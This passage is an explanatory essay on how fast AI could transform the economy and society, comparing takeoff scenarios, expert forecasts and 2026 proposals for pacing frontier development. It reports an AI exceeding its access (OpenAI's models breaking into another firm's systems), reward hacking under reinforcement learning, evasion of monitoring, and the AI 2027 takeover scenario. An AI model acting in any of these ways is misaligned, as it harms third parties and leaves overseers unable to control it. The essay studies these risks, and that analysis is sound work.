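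Other evidence suggests the extra code isn't simply worse. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

The figures for the whole economy moved little. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, a rise at the low end of the range for the previous two years. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent with the effects of the stock market boom. Most of the spending on data centres goes on imports. These gains come from building and owning AI rather than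 using it, and Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

All this is what the weak-links theory would predict, but it isn't strong evidence for it. Firms may simply need more time to adopt the tools. By Jones and Tonetti's own arithmetic, even perfect automation of software would add only 1 or 2 per cent to output, which is hard to distinguish from the economy's ordinary ups and downs. The figures also fit Davidson and colleagues' account, since AI may not yet do 13 per cent of tasks in every sector, and even if it did, growth might take decades to explode. The evidence does count against the view that AI as capable as today's would transform the economy as soon as it existed.

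It also fits a possibility that 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* raises but sets aside. AI might become extremely good at mathematics and coding but still be unable to do so many other things that the economy carries on as before. The article mainly explores what happens if AI keeps improving. In its slower scenario, chip production and robots feed back on each other and remake the economy over five to twenty years, without superintelligence. But the scenario assumes AI workers that can carry out open-ended tasks on their own, so it isn't clearly a case of transformation before AGI.

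### What would count as transformation before AGI

Forecasters have to choose a definition of AGI before they look at the evidence. By Hassabis's definition, everything AI has done so far came before AGI, but someone who thinks chatbots became AGI in 2023 would say that every change since then came after it.

To count as radical, the change would have to be comparable to the Industrial Revolution. 80,000 Hours roughly estimates that the economy grew about 0.1 per cent a year after the invention of farming and more than 1 per cent a year with industry. Another tenfold rise would bring growth to between 20 and 30 per cent a year, above the threshold Nordhaus chose for an economic singularity. Given Trammell's point about new products, a large change in how long people live, how much they need to work or how states fight wars should also count, but no change of this size has happened.

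AI hasn't reached the broad grade either. That would require AI to become as hard to remove from daily life as electricity, and productivity to rise faster in most industries for several years. More than a billion people use AI, but most could probably still do without it, and productivity growth of 2.1 per cent is unremarkable.

Software security is the strongest case for calling AI narrowly transformative. A company can't opt out of the change, because attackers can use AI to search its programs for flaws even if the company doesn't. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone make a similar point about nuclear weapons, which permanently changed everyone's incentives. The effect on the public has been much smaller so far.

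Mathematics is harder to judge. Solved problems will stay solved, and young mathematicians choosing a topic now have to consider whether a machine will solve it first. But mathematicians still control much of how their field works. Thousands of them have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans, while OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as the author. The way mathematicians find proofs has probably changed permanently, but they haven't yet agreed on what they will reward one another for.

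## What fast and gradual scenarios predict for society

AI changed mathematics and software security in 2026, while productivity in the wider economy barely moved. A forecast therefore has to consider both how quickly AI improves and how quickly firms and institutions put it to use. Each speed can be high or low, which gives four cases.

### A year in each case

Imagine an insurance company with 1,000 people handling claims, in a year when the best AI can settle simple claims in January.

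If AI improves slowly and firms adopt it slowly, a car insurer's AI system can also settle some claims involving two drivers by December. The insurer has by then finished a trial, automated 3 per cent of the work and left thirty posts unfilled as people retired. Lawmakers who open hearings that year can pass a law two years later, when the technology is still much as the witnesses described it.

If AI improves slowly but firms adopt it fast, December's model is hardly better than January's, but the company and all its rivals now use it. AI does a third of the work, and perhaps 300 jobs have gone. The change is visible in the employment figures. Workers have little time to retrain, but lawmakers know what they are regulating.

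If both speeds are high, the company replaces its system in April and again in September. By December the AI settles every claim and gives the board better advice than the company's executives do. A law drafted in March covers a product that nobody sells by autumn, and a firm that waits for the law loses its customers.

If AI improves fast but firms adopt it slowly, a company's work would change little over a year. In December its staff would still be testing the AI model from January, and nobody would have lost a job. Meanwhile, the laboratory that built the model would have made as much progress that year as it used to make in five, and would be using its newest systems mainly to build the next ones.

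Late 2026 most resembles this last case, though with a much smaller gap. AI companies use their own models first, so AI can spread through AI research long before it reaches an insurer. Since August, Claude has led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development and taken part in over 90 per cent, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). The company has also studied more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once on its internal platform.

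Outsiders see little of the progress inside AI laboratories. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic came partly from unreleased models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders struggle to judge the pace because most research happens inside the laboratories. Sarma and colleagues want laboratories to track the automation of their own research in a standard format, because outsiders' guesses from indirect signs would be far less reliable.

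### Four worked-out scenarios

The best-known fast scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. Unreliable AI agents appear in 2025, and by early 2026 AI makes the company's research on algorithms 50 per cent faster. OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher that summer and superintelligence by December. The public learns through a leak in October how far the company's AI has advanced. In one ending, the United States keeps racing against China, and an AI with its own goals kills almost everyone by about 2030. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control of its AI, but a small committee gains enormous power.

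The AI Futures Project considered 2027 roughly the most likely single year, though its members' median dates were somewhat later. The group has since built a simulation, the AI Futures Model, and revised its dates several times.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder, in the *AI 2027* story | March 2027 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo's median | Late 2029 |
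| April 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo's median | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, whole group | Probably 2027 |

A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. It has a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The second milestone is harder, so the group's dates moved forward by more than it appears from the table.

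*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed the April change mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizon. By August the forecasters considered that measure a weak basis for the model, because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

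METR's report on Anthropic caused the November change. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the doubling in pace, which is a factor of about 1.7 on a logarithmic scale. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. It also puts the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

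Even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings, their own model had given a speed-up of that size by November a chance of less than 4 per cent. To get new dates from it, they kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. This result is fragile because it rests on runs that were very unlikely under the model. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. At 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range for the pace, the same calculation gives a speed-up from AI of only about 1.2. The blog post *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and advises against any plan that fails if the crucial events come later.

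Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) also predicts that AI will surpass people within a few years, but with less change to daily life. He expected agents that do real cognitive work in 2025, systems that produce new insights in 2026 and robots that do useful physical tasks in 2027. Whole classes of jobs would disappear in the 2030s, but people would still love their families and swim in lakes. He expected the change to stay gentle because each advance would quickly come to seem routine and society would grow rich enough to try new policies. Altman doesn't explain why the research loop would stay slow enough for this, and he even raises the possibility of doing a decade's research in a month.

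In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades. They distinguish four stages: the invention of AI methods, the development of products, adoption by individual users, and wider diffusion, which requires firms to reorganise. Each stage has its own speed limit. A hospital can't try out a diagnostic system as freely as a programmer tries out a chatbot, because mistakes harm patients. They expect people's work to consist increasingly of directing and checking AI. They also reject the idea that superintelligence would be an overwhelming force, arguing that people equipped with AI are far more powerful than people without it.

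In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled output and wages. They treat work as tasks of varying complexity, with machines taking over the simpler ones first. If enough tasks always remain too complex for machines, wages can rise forever. If human abilities have an upper limit, machines eventually do every task, which is how Korinek and Suh define AGI. They simulated reaching this point in twenty years and in five. Wages collapse in both simulations, but much sooner in the five-year one.

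### How the scenarios compare

| | *AI 2027* | *The Gentle Singularity* | *AI as Normal Technology* | Korinek and Suh's paths to AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From AGI to superintelligence** | Under a year | A few years, with no clear boundary | No such sequence | Not modelled |
| **Output growth** | Ordinary until superintelligence, then explosive | Fast, no figure | Rises over decades | Speeds up as machines replace labour |
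| **Jobs and wages** | Programmers first, most others within a few years | Whole classes of jobs go, incomes rise | More people supervise AI | Wages rise at first, then collapse |
| **Concentration of power** | Extreme | Low, if superintelligence is cheap and widespread | Low, unless governments restrict AI to a few firms | Income shifts to owners of machines |
| **Public warning** | Months | Continuous | Decades | Wages may fall before full automation |
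| **Time for safety research and law** | Months | Years | Decades | Five or twenty years before AGI |

The time from AGI to superintelligence depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and on whether those gains hold up from one generation to the next. *AI 2027* describes hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI working faster than people, so that a year of ordinary progress eventually takes about a week. Narayanan and Kapoor expect real-world testing and data collection to slow each generation.

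Once machines can do all the work, including making more machines, a shortage of workers no longer limits growth. Suppose the stock of machines produces half its own value each year, people reinvest 30 per cent of that output, and 5 per cent of the machines wear out. The stock then grows by 10 per cent a year for as long as materials and energy last. A superintelligent AI confined to a data centre doesn't remove that limit, which is why growth in *AI 2027* takes off only after robots and factories follow.

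Wages in Korinek and Suh's model depend on a race between automation and investment. Workers displaced by machines look for other jobs, which pushes down wages in those jobs. Investment pushes wages up because better-equipped workers produce more. If automation is slow, investment can outpace it. If machines take over a large share of tasks within a few years, wages can fall even while people still have plenty of work. After full automation, employers would pay a person no more than the cost of having a machine do the same work. Altman's optimism about incomes therefore depends on redistribution or on people owning shares in the machines.

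A lead in AI brings more power when progress is faster. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind American ones. If progress became ten times as fast and the lag in months stayed the same, the gap between their systems would grow from about half a year of ordinary progress to about five years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that knowledge leaks, but it has to leak quickly to narrow the lead, and a laboratory can slow this by keeping its best models to itself.

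Even the belief that a decisive lead is possible can be dangerous. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that states can count missiles but not AI capability. Two rivals could both expect to win a war, or one could attack because it feared falling behind.

The public gets its warning from the systems companies release and from visible accidents. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with several *AI 2027* contributors that set out many points of agreement, including that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. Such an explosion would be the most extreme form of the fourth case in the insurance company example.

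Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that Congress can take several years to act. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives nine months after a superhuman coder. If a law takes three years, those nine months would be over before most bills reached a vote. Safety researchers might fare better, because AI could speed up their work too. But people would still have to check whatever the AI found, and Infobae reports that Anthropic used only 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research and development on safety during one week in July.

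### Does gradual mean safe?

OpenAI's strategy long assumed that a slow takeoff would be safer. In 2023 Altman wrote that many at the company thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", meaning that AGI arrives soon but then improves slowly. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a post that tries to make the strongest case for this view, argues that starting early makes a slow takeoff more likely. It concedes that a late and slow takeoff would be better still.

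One reason is that only a handful of companies led the field in 2023, all of them Western, so agreement would be easier then than later. Another is compute overhang, which is existing computing power that nobody yet uses for advanced AI. If AGI arrives when the world has a huge stock of suitable chips, its developers can run it on all of them at once. If it arrives early, they have to wait for factories to make more. The post adds that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because powerful systems then exist for researchers to experiment on and governments to react to.

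A critic in the comments objected, "You can't just choose 'slow takeoff'", arguing that the technology mostly determines the speed and that companies can do little except make the takeoff start sooner. Another commenter treated speeding up as a bet and made up some odds. If a fast takeoff is possible and controlling AI is hard, humanity's chance of survival is 0 per cent if companies speed up and 1 per cent if they don't. If overhangs matter and controlling AI is merely tricky, speeding up raises the chance from 5 to 50 per cent. If the two cases are equally likely, the average chance is 25 per cent with acceleration and 3 per cent without.

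On those numbers, speeding up is the better choice unless a fast takeoff is about 98 per cent certain. But that result depends almost entirely on the supposed rise from 5 to 50 per cent, for which the commenter gave no evidence. Another commenter questioned the premise about chips. The chip supply chain is fragile and runs through several countries, so hardware growth may be easier to slow than software growth.

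The strategy also relies on using each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. That works only while people can tell good safety research from bad. A reader of the post doubted that people could do this once the AI was more intelligent than them. A slower takeoff would give people more time to learn how to check the work, but they might still fail.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could permanently lose control of their future without any sudden jump in AI capabilities and without any AI plotting to seize power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can fill all these roles better and more cheaply, institutions that rely on people will lose out to those that don't, and the remaining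 institutions will have less reason to do what people want.

States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since some of them neglect citizens whose taxes they don't need. The losses can also reinforce one another. Firms that no longer need workers can use their wealth to lobby for laws that favour automation, while AI-made media persuade voters to accept them. Each step might look sensible to the person who takes it. A manager might let an AI make hiring decisions because it makes fewer mistakes, but millions of such decisions together might leave people without control over their future.

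One objection is that people would still own property and vote, and that AIs which did what their users wanted would warn them. Kulveit and colleagues think individual loyalty isn't enough, because an AI that faithfully serves a company will help it win even if the competition as a whole leaves people worse off. Norway has a great deal of oil and a government that answers to its citizens, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. The disagreement depends mainly on whether institutions built when people were indispensable would survive once they weren't, which no country has tested.

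In late 2026, a related argument began among AI companies over "handoverism", the idea of deliberately letting AIs take charge. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who finds it easy to oppose a handover in principle but observes that organisations tend to give AI an ever larger role whatever their original goal. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar mechanism. Boaz Barak wants people to keep control with the help of AI monitoring, but thinks they will lose it quickly on the current path.

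A gradual takeoff protects people better than a fast one from dangers they can see and correct, such as a faulty model or mass unemployment. It offers much less protection against a loss of human influence that brings steady benefits and never causes alarm.

### What experts expect

In a 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers directly about the feedback loop. The question described an argument that, if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. Rendall and colleagues report that more than half of the respondents thought the argument had at least about an even chance of being broadly correct. This doesn't mean that most of them expected an explosion, because the middle answer, "about even", covered 41 to 60 per cent, and the question assumed that AI already did nearly all the research.

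In the first survey, in 2016, the median researcher saw a 20 per cent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty years. Most respondents evidently expected progress to accelerate eventually, but did not expect a fast takeoff.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of specialists in AI, economics and policy. In 2025 it asked them how likely three scenarios for AI in 2030 were. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, shortens years of research to days or weeks and develops new cancer treatments on its own. On average, the experts gave this a 23 per cent chance. They gave 28 per cent to a slow scenario, in which AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform much, and 49 per cent to something in between. The median expert expected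 that by 2040 AI would have had about as much effect as electricity or the car.

These forecasts describe a large change over fifteen years and include a fast scenario worth taking seriously. They predate METR's report, and in late 2026 some forecasters became far more alarmed than the panel. Mother Jones quotes Ajeya Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Most people who fear an AI takeover still expect the gravest danger to come later.

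Economists' forecasts tend to be lower because they usually leave out AGI. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) used published studies to plot five paths for world output per person up to 2050. The paths range from modest growth through an intelligence explosion to human extinction. They found that AI researchers usually assume AGI will arrive, while economists usually don't and base their estimates on models such as GPT-4. The two groups may therefore disagree less about AGI's effect on an economy than about whether to include AGI in the forecast.

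### The record for 2025 and 2026

| Scenario | Prediction | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Unreliable agents in 2025, most useful for coding and research | Right |
| *AI 2027* | AI makes algorithmic research 50% faster by early 2026 | About right |
| *AI 2027* | China about six months behind | Right |
| *AI 2027* | The leading company keeps racing, without calling for a slowdown | Wrong |
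| *The Gentle Singularity* | Agents do real cognitive work in 2025 | Right |
| *The Gentle Singularity* | AI produces new insights in 2026 | Right |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Economic effects come long after capabilities | Right so far |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | No rapid self-improvement | In doubt |
| Korinek and Suh's five-year path | Machines do every task by about 2029 | Growth still ordinary |

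*AI 2027* has done surprisingly well for such a specific story, but its record is mixed. Early in 2026 its authors found that the measures they had quantified advanced at only about 65 per cent of the predicted pace during 2025. Their claim to be five months ahead in November is about a different quantity, how much AI speeds up AI research. The verdict on the early 2026 prediction also depends on their own reading of the evidence. In May they estimated that AI was making overall progress 1.2 times as fast, which is roughly what a 50 per cent gain in algorithms would bring if algorithms account for half of progress.

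The acceleration could also have other causes. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best scores on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Around the same time, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, arrived, and developers made more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. AI was doing little AI research then, so the pace can double without an intelligence explosion. METR's figure of 80 per cent for AI's contribution is a guess.

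The predictions that Altman gave dates for have held up, though they were fairly vague. AI's solutions to long-open mathematical problems, for example, easily count as new insights. His claim that the change would be gentle is harder to judge. Daily life is still mostly normal, but OpenAI's models broke into another firm's systems in July, and in September the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security.

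Productivity figures have so far supported Narayanan and Kapoor, who predict little visible change for years, and so has the failure of OpenAI's agents at many ordinary research tasks. But two uneventful years don't add much support, because *AI 2027* also predicts ordinary growth for that period. The two scenarios disagree mainly about what happens inside laboratories, and most of the evidence on that is confidential. Korinek and Suh's five-year path looks somewhat less likely than it did in 2024, because half of that time has passed with no sign of it in the growth figures.

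The clearest surprise was that the heads of competing laboratories publicly asked for slower progress in 2026, which few people who wrote scenarios in 2025 had expected.

### Choosing the pace

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that developers might agree to limit the yearly growth of AI capability. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposed that each laboratory work out how fast it could safely advance and promise not to go faster, unless keeping to that speed meant falling behind a demonstrably less careful rival.

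In September 2026, Amodei called for this kind of restraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators inside AI companies, cooperation between democratic governments and industry, and eventually coordination with China. Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, but President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins" and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Trump and the leaders of six technology companies still signed a White House Accord on safety on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding", but Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that it is not legally enforceable.

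In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes pacing as choosing how fast development goes, faster when security and institutions can cope and slower when they can't. This differs from a pause, and Leicht adds that nobody knows how to pace development in practice.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to pass certain levels of perplexity until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower number is better. A model has a perplexity of 4 if it is as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely words. Pachocki thought AI might bring fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, too fast for safety work to keep up, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*.

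Altman and Brockman took up the proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that people may be unable to control an AI vastly beyond their understanding, even if it is perfectly aligned, so there should be limits on how far AI exceeds people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also write that companies need shared standards, because a laboratory that pauses alone is at a disadvantage.

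Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures but warned that the measure covers only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code or solve scientific problems. His comparison of OpenAI's models, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, shows how much this omission matters. Loss is another way of expressing perplexity, and lower is again better.

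| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also fears that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to seek a high score by any means. He would combine several measures, including tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor.

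In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the limit despite finding more faults in it. It is easy to cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z gives some real text a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. The limit also leaves companies free to keep discovering better methods. If a year of discoveries made training eight times as efficient and the limit then ended, companies could use them all at once, causing a jump in the takeoff that the limit was meant to slow. Larsen and colleagues think the time gained could still be worth it, and would like to limit research on algorithms as well.

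Anthropic has tried to slow the research loop directly. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build more capable ones. It also wants Congress to require all leading laboratories to wait 60 to 90 days, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. A waiting period in effect sets a minimum generation time, the quantity Ord's theorem depends on. The table shows how many rounds of self-improvement would fit into a year if each had to wait for the one before.

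| Time needed to build the next model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

A two-week wait makes little difference while a model takes months to build. If AI shortened the work to a week, a 90-day wait would cut the number of rounds from 52 a year to fewer than four. The rule would therefore slow development most in the fast takeoffs that people worry about. The effect would be smaller than these figures suggest, because researchers could keep using older models during the wait, and because Anthropic exempts safety work and decides for itself what counts as safety.

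Tech Trenches also complains that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the six-week delay, and notes that the announcement came eleven days after the company's shares began trading. Amodei wants to address the problem of trust by having outside evaluators work inside the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposes that the law require these evaluators, along with risk assessments, audits and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still opposes a complete pause, because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

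The same fear is the main objection to pacing. ChinaTalk argues that it is overstated, because Chinese laboratories progress partly by learning from American models' answers, copying American methods that have already worked and benefiting from leaks. Without that help they would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven. If American companies held each model back for six months, Chinese laboratories would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink America's lead, though probably not eliminate it.

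So the critic of 2023 was only partly right that nobody can choose a slow takeoff. The gain from each round of research depends mostly on the technology, but companies and governments can make the rounds longer. Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows down by much.
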